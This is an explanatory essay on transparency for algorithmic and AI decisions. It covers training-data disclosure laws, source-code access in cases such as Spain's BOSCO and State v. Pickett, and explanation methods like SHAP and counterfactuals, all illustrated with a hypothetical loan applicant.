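California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text or images. It required developers to post documentation on their websites by 1 January 2026, and requires it again before each new release or substantial modification. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, but exempts those used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

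The documentation must include a high-level summary covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, the number of data points (which can be a range), when the developer collected the data, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The law has no size threshold, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law covers them.

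Unlike the EU, California provides no template. OpenAI's posting groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator may learn of a dataset and a collection period to investigate, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

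Enforcement is also weaker. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AB 2013 puts no agency in charge. The state attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they could not collect penalties. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may invite a much larger copyright claim. The paper concludes that some developers may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

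xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has challenged the law in court. In its complaint of December 2025, it argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It also argues that the law is too vague and that forcing it to describe its data violates the free speech guarantee of the First Amendment. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level product information, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

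On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law during the case, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeals ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but Lawfare expects the free speech standard the court applies to matter for other AI transparency laws.

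### Matching the disclosure to the question

Shen and colleagues argue that both laws have a gap between their goals and the disclosures they require. They distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to it. A description may be enough for a customer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data. People who want to know whether a provider used their data need "membership access", which lets them submit a name or document and get a yes or no. An auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represent the population.

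According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires membership access. This is true of the public summaries, but the GDPR's right of access should let some people find out whether their data was used in training. A lender that trains on its customers' loan records can look Ana up by her customer number and tell her whether her records were included, but a language model's developer may have no practical way to find every mention of her in trillions of words.

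Neither public summary would help Ana, because her lender's formula is not a general-purpose model and doesn't generate content. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require that deployers get information about the training data, but in her case that information would go to the lender. Ana or a regulator would need a description of the loan records.

### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed a format for describing datasets. The idea came from the electronics industry, where components come with a datasheet listing their characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

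A datasheet for the lender's loan records might include these entries:

- **Motivation:** to predict which borrowers will miss a payment in the first year.
- **Composition:** the number of loans and defaults, in total and by district.
- **Collection:** past loans only, so there are no results for applicants whom the lender refused.
- **Cleaning:** how the lender treated missing incomes and disputed late payments.
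- **Uses:** not for mortgages, which the records do not cover.

If the composition entry showed only a handful of borrowers from district D, a regulator could question the 30-point deduction without seeing any customer files. The collection entry points to a less obvious gap in the data. If the lender refused most past applicants from district D, it never found out how many of them would have repaid, and retraining on its own records will not fill that gap.

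A datasheet passes the data-use test if its readers can list what is in the dataset, where it came from and why, and can notice a problem like these. But datasheets are usually voluntary, and their writers are describing their own work. Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, found that only 44.2% of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face had a model card, the equivalent document for a model.

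### Tracing an output back to training examples

A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole. Researchers have also tried to identify which training examples influenced a particular output. The most direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results. Suppose the lender removes one borrower from district D who defaulted, and the deduction for the district falls from 30 points to 24 while the other weights stay the same. Ana's score rises from 500 to 506, so that borrower's record had lowered it by 6 points, but she would still be refused.

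Retraining a large model for every example would cost far too much. Koh and Liang (2017) therefore adapted influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. Let L be the loss, a measure of the model's error, and n the number of training examples. The change in the loss on a given output after removing one example is approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(example)

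On the right, ∇L(example) measures how the example's loss changes with each weight. H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is small where changing them would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data. ∇L(output) measures how much the output's loss changes when the weights change. A positive result means that removing the example would increase the output's loss, so the example had helped.

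Koh and Liang also used the method to find training examples that were probably mislabeled, so that a person could check those first. This is perhaps its most practical use for data disclosure. The method is less dependable for explaining a single output, because the formula assumes that training has settled on one best set of weights, which is not true of large neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that the estimates were often wrong for deep networks. Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was typically spread over many passages, so there may be no single source to report.

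OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo language models, searches trillions of tokens of training data for long word-for-word matches, and shows the matching documents within seconds. A reader can then judge whether those documents are reliable. The developers warn, however, that a match does not mean the document caused the output. The model might have written the same sentence without it, and the search misses documents that taught the model a fact in different words. The tool also requires the full training data, which the institute publishes.

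Without access to the training data, outsiders have only the model's outputs, which are weak evidence of whether a text was included. Shen and colleagues note that a model can retain a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that the developer left it out. They also cite work in which models generated, word for word, passages that were not in the training data.

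At best, tracing would let Ana's lender identify the few borrowers whose defaults produced the deduction for district D. That would help a regulator decide whether so few cases justify lowering the score of everyone who lives there. But the lender could not simply show Ana the records, because they are other people's personal data.

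## Giving access to source code

Source code is usually read by auditors, defendants' experts or campaign groups, and seldom by the people the decisions are about. The OECD's transparency principle generally doesn't cover disclosing code, and the EU's Court of Justice has said that handing over an algorithm is not an explanation. Yet Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code of BOSCO, the electricity-discount program, because a description of the program was not enough to check whether it followed the law.

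### BOSCO and Civio's calculator

The discount, known as the *bono social*, is for pensioners, unemployed people and other vulnerable customers. It took 25% or 40% off the bill in 2018, according to a press note from CNMC (2018), the Spanish competition and markets regulator. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* put its value at €137 a year for someone earning less than €470 a month.

People apply through their electricity company, which types their details into BOSCO. The program checks these details against the legal conditions, using tax and social security records, and shows a green or red flag that the company has to follow. BOSCO gives a reason only when it could not complete the check, so most people it turns down never learn which condition they failed.

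The government tightened the conditions in 2017, and existing recipients had to apply again. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public institutions, worked with CNMC on an online calculator that told people whether they qualified. More than 300,000 people had used its help by 2019, according to Civio's *being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). The calculator also gave Civio its own version of the rules to check BOSCO's answers against.

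Some of BOSCO's answers did not match the rules. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, from a group that campaigns for free software, describes a retired widow whom BOSCO automatically rejected, although she qualified as a pensioner even if her income was over the limit. Civio also told the courts that the program required large families to submit consent forms that the rules did not call for.

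Nobody outside the government knows how many people such errors affected. AlgorithmWatch reports over half a million rejected applications, but many of those rejections were presumably correct. FSFE compares about 1.5 million approved recipients with an estimated 4.5 million who qualified, but the gap includes people who never applied. The first court to hear the case called Civio's allegation of errors unfounded, reasoning that when BOSCO lacks the data for a check, the applicant gets a request for documents, not a refusal.

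Civio found the mismatches without seeing the source code. It had the published rules, a second program that applied them, and applicants who reported their results. This method works only for errors that someone runs into and reports, so Civio wanted the code so it could check for others.

### Seven years of litigation

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry in charge of BOSCO for the technical specification, the test results, the source code and anything else that would show how the program worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal in Spain. In February 2019 the country's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property law.

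The ministry then handed over a functional analysis of what the program does and how, and a list of test cases describing the situations an applicant might be in and BOSCO's response to each. Civio sued for the source code.

The government argued in court that disclosing the source code would be dangerous. An official in charge of the system warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to access data on applicants' disabilities or their history as victims of gender violence. The official said attackers might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, which advises the state on computer security, added that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

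A court in Madrid ruled against Civio in December 2021, and the National Court did the same in April 2024. Both treated BOSCO as a mere tool within an administrative procedure. The first court reasoned that a refused applicant could challenge the decision, whose legality depends on the law and not on the software. It also thought the two documents already showed whether the program worked correctly.

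### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court reversed both rulings on 11 September 2025. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025) held that Civio has a right to the code and ordered the state to provide it.

The court started from the duty of public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. It said that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters that make up the code. It found a functional explanation insufficient because nobody could use it to verify in detail that the program's instructions matched the legal conditions. The judges gave weight to the fact that BOSCO gives no reasons for its decisions, which makes errors hard to notice, and to the "multiplier effect" of an error that the program repeats in every similar case. They also noted that no independent authority supervises such programs.

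This answers the lower court's point about the two documents fairly well, because a functional analysis describes what the program should do, and a programmer may have written something else. But the court also said that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of an automated decision is not the same as a duty to provide source code, though it does not rule out such a duty.

The court agreed with the state that copyright covers BOSCO, and Civio conceded this at the hearing in July 2025. But copyright exists largely so that creators can recover their investment, which carries little weight when a public body has written a program for a public task and does not compete in a market with it. The court suggested that the state could deal with the risk of copying by making Civio promise confidentiality or forbidding it to pass the code on.

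The court could not reopen questions of evidence, so it accepted that disclosure increases security risk. But the experts had said this of all software, and if such a general risk were decisive, no one could ever get source code under the transparency law. The lower courts had failed to weigh the risk against the public interest in this particular program. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also reveal flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data.

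Under the judgment, transparency *may* sometimes require access to code, and courts weigh the interests in each case. Civio described the ruling more broadly, announcing that it applies to any algorithm public administrations use that affects citizens. Because the ruling rests on a right to information that public bodies hold, Ana could not use it against a private lender.

More than a year later, the state has not delivered the code. Civio's *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones*, a membership appeal from around the start of December 2026, lists BOSCO's code among the things a court has ordered and Civio still lacks. There are therefore no findings from the code, and it is still unknown whether it contains further errors. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports a €25,000 grant to Civio to make new requests to other agencies, including the social security and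 employment services, and to record how they resist the ruling.

### Written rules and learned weights

BOSCO is a favourable case for code access because it applies rules written in a decree. A reader can check the program against the decree, condition by condition. If the decree entitled certain pensioners whatever their income, but the program rejected applicants over an income limit before checking whether they were pensioners, the reader would see both the error and its cause.

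Errors of this kind are common enough to make looking for them worthwhile. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. Citron argued that agencies should publish the code of such systems.

A learned model is different because nobody wrote the rule. Imagine that Ana's lender and a competitor buy the same program and each train it on their own customers' records. The first lender gets the familiar formula. The second gets one that deducts 15 points for a late payment and nothing for district D, but is otherwise the same. Ana would score 500 at the first lender and 555 at the second, although their source code is identical. An expert who read the code could learn how the program chooses weights and check that it handles missing incomes correctly, but could not say why Ana got her score.

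Having the training data as well as the code would help more, because the auditor could repeat the training. But training often involves chance, for example in the order in which the program processes the records, so repeating it may produce slightly different weights. To explain Ana's score, the auditor needs the weights the lender actually used.

A person can read the weights of a five-number formula and see how it reaches a decision, but can't follow the millions of weights in a neural network. Having the network's weights still helps an auditor, because it provides a working copy to experiment on, changing one input at a time and watching the output. The lender could often allow the same experiments by letting the auditor submit test cases to its own system, provided the auditor can trust that system to treat test cases like real ones.

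### "Accountable Algorithms" and its critics

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on source code, arguing that disclosing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision-maker to account.

They consider access to source code insufficient because reading a program seldom establishes what it will do in every situation, and testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Serious faults can also persist in public code. The Heartbleed bug, which exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the world's secure websites, was in openly available code for about two years before anyone reported it. A reader also has no guarantee that the published program is the one that made the decision.

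One of their examples is the US lottery for immigrant visas. Even if the government published a flawless program, an applicant could not tell whether officials had run it once or had rerun it until a friend won, because the source code does not show how officials used it.

Disclosure isn't necessary either, they argue, because cryptography can prove some things about a program without revealing it. Ana's lender could do this in two stages. Before it takes any applications, it publishes a commitment

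c = H(f, r)

Here f is the formula, r is a long random number and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. No one can work out the formula from c, and the lender cannot later find a different formula that gives the same c. After scoring Ana, the lender gives her a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that convinces her of a statement without disclosing anything else. It shows that the lender knows an f and an r such that H(f, r) = c and f gives 500 for her record. Ana can then be sure that the lender used the formula it had fixed in advance.

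Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applied the same announced procedure to everyone. It would have been little use to the widow whom BOSCO rejected, because she could have received a valid proof that the program applied the same wrong rule to her as to every other widow. Kroll and colleagues recognise that regularity does not make a rule lawful, and want lawmakers and engineers to agree beforehand on which other properties a system should be shown to have. But someone must then translate the law into a precise property, and BOSCO's programmers may have gone wrong at that step.

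Their method also has to be part of the design from the start. BOSCO's developers published no commitments, so the choice in court was between the code and a description of it. Another objection, that the proofs take too much computation, has become weaker. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output in under 15 minutes, which is slow for a chatbot but acceptable for a loan decision.

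Source code can be useful evidence even if it is not sufficient on its own. It has exposed faults that other evidence missed, including one in the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixed DNA samples. In 2016, a federal judge gave a defence expert, Nathan Adams, access to the program's code. Adams found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data from the calculation. Code seems to be good evidence about written procedures but poor evidence about learned weights or how people ran the program.

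### Publishing the code: Twitter and X

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations. It left out the training data and the trained weights of its main ranking model, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, so outsiders could not run the system as Twitter did.

The most informative part was a short list of fixed weights. The network predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, and the ranking multiplied each probability by its weight and added up the results. The weight was 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 for a report. A given probability of a reply therefore added 27 times as much to a post's score as the same probability of a like. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, considered this formula the main thing the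 release revealed. The weights were readable because people had chosen them by hand.

Readers also found labels in the code that marked whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter deleted the labels and said it had used them only for statistics, but readers could not tell from the code alone whether that was true of the running system. The company then left the published code largely unchanged for about two years, so it became increasingly unclear how much of it was still in use.

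In January 2026 the company, now called X, published the code of a rebuilt system. A model based on the Grok language model now predicts users' reactions from their past behaviour, and X says it has removed every hand-designed feature. The ranking still adds up weighted probabilities, but X did not publish the weights. Researchers therefore learned less about X's priorities from the newer code than from the older code, because training had replaced most of the written rules and the weights were missing.

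The public arguably learned more about the ranking's effects from a study done without the code than from the code itself. In February 2023, before the release, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recorded what Twitter's ranking showed to several hundred users and compared it with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. The released formula's heavy weighting of replies suggests one reason for this but doesn't prove it.

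### Access for a defendant's expert

A court can give code to a single expert under conditions that the public would not accept. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court heard the case of Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Part of the evidence came from TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treated the code as a trade secret.

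The company offered to let the expert inspect the code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would be liable for $1 million if the material leaked. Its founder also argued that reading the code was pointless, because the program has about 170,000 lines and a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. The defence replied that software engineers review the parts that matter, along with the test records and the history of known bugs, rather than reading a program from the first line to the last.

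The appeals court ruled for Pickett. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may inspect the code and the development records to challenge the program's reliability before trial. The inspection takes place under a protective order that forbids the defense's expert to share them. Courts consider, among other factors, how specific the request is and how well an order can protect the company. Wexler had argued for much the same in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), reasoning that protective orders already handle business secrets in civil cases.

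The defendant's expert can examine things that readers of Twitter's code never saw, such as bug reports, but other defendants may learn nothing from the result. The defendant also has to find and pay the expert, which would make little sense for Ana's loan.

### Access for a regulator

Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, see the source code of a high-risk system if they make a reasoned request. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. It must keep anything it receives confidential.

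Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so an authority could in principle use this power against Ana's lender or its supplier. It would probably start with the documentation and training data, which it can access under Article 74(12), and might find the shortage of borrowers from district D there. Starting there makes sense for learned models, because an authority can usually learn more from the data than from the code.

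However, Article 74(13) mentions source code but not weights, the numbers that determine a model's results, whereas the Act's procedure for outside assessment of certain systems, mostly biometric ones, expressly provides access to trained models and their parameters. A provider could therefore argue that Article 74(13) lets an authority read the source code but not the weights. The authority would presumably answer that it cannot assess the system without the weights.

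### Clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit a government's power to demand source code. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), in force since 2018, bars member states from requiring access to source code owned by someone from another member state as a condition for selling or using the software. The ban covers only mass-market software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, has a broader clause that also protects the algorithms expressed in the code.

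The USMCA makes an exception for regulators and courts that need code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, as long as they protect it from disclosure. The exception would cover an order like the one in *Pickett*, but probably not a law requiring every foreign supplier of credit-scoring software to publish its code before selling it. Irion (2022) warned in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that accountability will suffer if trade law restricts access to code in this way. Independent researchers are the most at risk of losing access, because the exception does not mention them.

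BOSCO would raise no such problem, since the Spanish state owns it. Governments can also require code access in their own purchasing contracts, because the USMCA's digital trade chapter does not apply to public procurement. Political support for trade clauses that restrict such access has weakened. The US stopped backing one in World Trade Organization talks in October 2023, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies, and the text negotiators produced in 2024 does not include one.

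### The rerun test

Someone who has received source code can rerun it to test whether it accounts for a decision. For Ana's refusal, this test has five steps, each of which can fail differently.

1. **Obtain the code, the weights and the input record.** The lender may supply a program without the file of weights, which leaves nothing to run. It may also supply Ana's current record instead of the one it used. If it has since deleted a mistaken late payment, the rerun gives 540, and the auditor may wrongly blame the program. The lender therefore needs to save the record as it stood at the moment of the decision.
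2. **Rebuild the program.** An old version of a software library may no longer be available, or the program may depend on outside systems. BOSCO consults tax and social security databases, so Civio could not simply run it on a laptop. It would need invented records in the same format.
3. **Rerun it on the record.** The lender's formula always gives the same answer. Programs that use random numbers, such as TrueAllele, can vary from one run to the next, and so can language models. The auditor then needs the original random seed (the number that starts the random sequence), or a margin of error that both sides agreed on before the test.
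4. **Match the recorded output.** The result should be 500. But a program that printed 500 for every applicant would also pass.
5. **Confirm that the disclosed version is the deployed one.** The lender could hand over a tidy copy while another version makes the decisions, or it could have changed the weights after refusing Ana.

The fourth step needs more than one case even when everybody is honest. Suppose the disclosed formula deducts 70 points for a late payment and nothing for district D. Ana still scores 500, so an auditor who checked only her case would miss that her address counted against her. The auditor could tell the two formulas apart by testing an applicant with the same income, savings and late payment who lives in another district, because she scores 530 under the real formula and 500 under the disclosed one. A good sample includes approved and refused applicants, cases close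 to the threshold, and pairs who differ in one feature.

For the fifth step, the auditor can compare the fingerprint of the disclosed files with one that the lender's system stored alongside each decision. This proves little if the lender could have altered the stored fingerprints. It is safer for the lender to deposit a fingerprint with a regulator or another third party whenever it changes the program or the weights, much as Kroll and colleagues propose. The auditor should also watch the live system process a few test applications, because the lender could have deposited the fingerprint of a file that the system doesn't use.

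## Explaining what caused a score

An auditor who reruns the lender's program on Ana's record and gets 500 has confirmed the score but still doesn't know which parts of her record caused it. To find out, the auditor has to change the record and run the program again. A causal explanation describes how such changes would affect the output.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

This idea of explanation comes from the interventionist account of causation. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that a successful explanation shows how an outcome depends on its circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E on this account if some possible intervention on C would change E, or at least the probability of E. Explaining E requires a true rule that connects C to E, the actual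 value of C, and a way to work out what E would have been for other values of C. For Ana's score, the rule is the formula, the actual value of C is her record, and a short calculation gives the score she would have had with a different record.

The account also excludes facts that are true but irrelevant. A man who takes birth control pills doesn't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. Likewise, the lender may have Ana's phone number on file, but if changing the number leaves her score at 500, it doesn't belong in the explanation.

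An intervention has to be "surgical", meaning that it affects the outcome only through the thing one changes. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms, so someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger won't cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a value, to distinguish it from observing one.

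The difference matters for district D. Suppose its residents earn €10,000 less than other applicants on average but are otherwise similar. Their scores will be 50 points lower on average, and someone who compared only the two groups' scores might attribute the whole gap to the address. Changing only the address in Ana's record raises her score by 30 points, which is the address's own effect. The other 20 points come from the difference in income.

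Some rules hold only within a certain range. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it only until the force gets too large. "Each extra thousand euros of income adds 2 points" is true of the lender's formula at any income, but in a more complicated model it might be true only for incomes near Ana's, and a good explanation would state that limit.

Critics object that, on this account, the most detailed explanation is always the best, because it answers the most questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The full list of a neural network's weights would answer every such question about its output, but no loan officer could use it. Vaassen's definition of transparency avoids this problem by requiring that the person be in a position to understand the explanation.

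### Causes of the score and causes of default

A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this explicit by separating a person's true characteristics from the values that go into the algorithm. If someone types 60 instead of 30 into Ana's income field, her score rises by 60 points. Nobody can tell from the formula whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay.

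The difference is clearest with Ana's address, which lowers her score by 30 points even though moving across the district boundary probably wouldn't change her ability to repay. Perhaps a factory in the district closed and many of its workers defaulted. Like the barometer needle, the address would then be a sign of trouble without causing it.

To explain the refusal, the lender needs to know only what affected the score. If it also told Ana that late payments cause people to default, or that moving would make her a safer borrower, it would need evidence about borrowers as well as about its model.

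### What SHAP attributes to each item

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known feature attribution method. SHAP divides the difference between one output and the average output among the features. Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 40, savings of 6 and 0.25 late payments, and a fifth of them live in district D. Their average score is then 500 + 80 + 30 − 10 − 6 = 594. Ana's score of 500 is 94 points lower, and SHAP divides those 94 points among the features.

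| Feature | Weight | Ana | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 30 | 40 | −20 |
| Savings | 5 | 2 | 6 | −20 |
| Late payments | −40 | 1 | 0.25 | −30 |
| District D | −30 | 1 | 0.2 | −24 |
| Total | | | | −94 |

Each value is the weight times the difference between Ana's figure and the average. This shortcut works for linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. In these, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves for independent features, a feature's SHAP value depends only on its own distance from the average. Ana's late payment would get −30 even if she earned 100. (Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the formula's constant, here 500, as the starting point for the sum. But 500 − 94 is 406, so the correct starting point is the average score.)

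For other models, SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the average output and fills in Ana's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. Because the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders, of which there are 24 for four features. In symbols, the value for feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

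Here d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have Ana's values. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

SHAP values depend heavily on the reference group. Ana's income added 60 points in the earlier table but subtracts 20 here. Both figures are correct, because the first is relative to someone with no income and the second to the average applicant. If the lender compared her only with other applicants from district D, the average for that feature would be 1, and her address would get −30 × (1 − 1) = 0. Her address would still lower her score by 30 points, but the explanation would no longer show it. Anyone who receives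 SHAP values therefore needs to know which group they refer to.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to fill in the features that the calculation hasn't yet taken from Ana. Suppose everyone in district D, and nobody else, has a certain phone prefix, which is on file but ignored by the formula. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Under this definition, once Ana's prefix is included, the missing address is filled in with one from district D, and the output drops by 24. Averaging over the possible orders gives the prefix and the address −12 each. Janzing and colleagues gave a similar example and argued that giving the prefix a share is a mistake, because changing the prefix alone never changes the output. They would draw the missing values from all applicants, regardless of which features have already been taken from Ana, which corresponds to Pearl's do-operator. The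 address then gets −24 and the prefix gets 0.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes problems with both choices. Janzing's version feeds the model records that could not exist, such as an address in district D with another district's prefix. The conditional version requires another model of how the features are related. But some researchers think it is right to credit a feature that the model doesn't use directly. If the lender replaced the address with the prefix, the conditional version would still show that the district mattered.

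*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends choosing the type of average by purpose, and favors unconditional averages for explaining the model itself. Ana's question calls for that kind of explanation, so the table above uses unconditional averages. This version is often called "interventional" SHAP, but *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that it ignores real-world causal links between features, such as the effect of income on savings.

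### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies different inputs that would have led to a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant because she earns £30,000, but would have accepted her if she earned £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant, which they compare to Pearl's "mini-surgeries", and they note that it requires no knowledge of causes in the world. Ana was 60 points short and could have gained them in several ways.

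| Change to Ana's record | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income 60 | 560 | approval |
| Savings 14 | 560 | approval |
| No late payment | 540 | refusal |
| Address outside district D | 530 | refusal |
| No late payment and address outside district D | 570 | approval |

Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change ideal, but which change is smallest depends on the measure. In euros, the change in savings is smaller, at 12,000 against 30,000 for income. But if applicants' incomes typically differ by 15,000 euros and their savings by 4,000, the change in income is twice the typical difference and the change in savings is three times, so the change in income is smaller. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one. Whether Ana could realistically double her income is a question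 of recourse.

The late payment has the largest SHAP value, yet removing it does not get Ana the loan. This is because SHAP values account for the 94 points between Ana and the average applicant, while a counterfactual is a change that would close the 60-point gap between Ana and approval. If the lender lowered its threshold to 540, every SHAP value would stay the same, but removing the late payment would be enough to get Ana the loan. If richer people began to apply, her SHAP values would change but her counterfactuals would not.

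If the late payment is a mistake, correcting it would raise Ana's score by 40 points, not 30. Neither method gives her this number directly. She could calculate it from the SHAP value and the average, since −30 / (1 − 0.25) = −40, but only if she knew that the model was linear. The table of her points would be more useful to her than either method.

### When an explanation rules something out

When features interact, the same explanation can fit models that behave very differently. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with one of two models, both of which give Ana a score of 500, below the threshold of 560. Model A deducts 30 points for a late payment and 30 for an address in district D. Model B deducts 60 points from applicants who have both and nothing from anyone else.

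If we compare Ana with an otherwise identical applicant who has neither the late payment nor the address, SHAP gives −30 to each under both models. In model B, whichever of the two is added second accounts for the whole 60-point drop, and each is second in half the orderings. But if the lender deletes the late payment, Ana's score rises to 530 under model A, and the lender still refuses her. Under model B it rises to 560, and she gets the loan. The SHAP values are correct for both models, but Ana can't tell from them whether deleting the late payment would get her the loan.

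*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) develops a general theory of this problem. The theory starts with the recipient's background knowledge, for instance that the model is a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. This leaves a set of possible models. Once Ana learns her score, only the models that give that score remain, and the explanation may narrow the set further.

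Ruling out a single odd model would not help her much, so Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the score alone left possible. They proved the following for continuous features.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
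| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth or any continuous function |
| A rule with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| A rule without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that Ana's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for records that share at least one exact value with hers. A tree with enough questions can isolate every other applicant in a tiny region and give any output there without changing her SHAP values. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

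The nearest counterfactual does better because it covers a whole region. Everyone closer to Ana than that counterfactual is also refused. But search programs generally find a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest. A rule without exceptions, or perfect "anchor", also covers a region. For example, Ana's lender refuses everyone with an income below 45, savings of 2 or less and at least one late payment. If this rule held for only 95% of such people, the exceptions could be anywhere in that region.

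These standards are demanding because an explanation counts as uninformative if it can't exclude anything with certainty, even though a customer might reasonably think it unlikely that her bank uses a wildly irregular model. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future research, and accept that uninformative explanations can still help engineers look for faults. The theorems also assume that two applicants almost never share an exact value, which is false for a yes-or-no feature such as district D. Still, the theorems give a lender a reason to disclose how complex its model is, because without that information the recipient may be unable to conclude anything from the explanation.

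### Explanation cards

In a related paper, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that providers supply this kind of information on a card with each explanation. The version of October 2026 describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan, and any advice she might give to a friend, depend on assumptions that the counterfactual does not support by itself:

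- **Monotonicity:** going further in the suggested direction does no harm, so $15,000 works if $14,000 does.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the approval holds for a range of values around the suggested record, so being two years older doesn't undo it.
- **Stability around the input:** the same change would also work for applicants whose records are close to hers.

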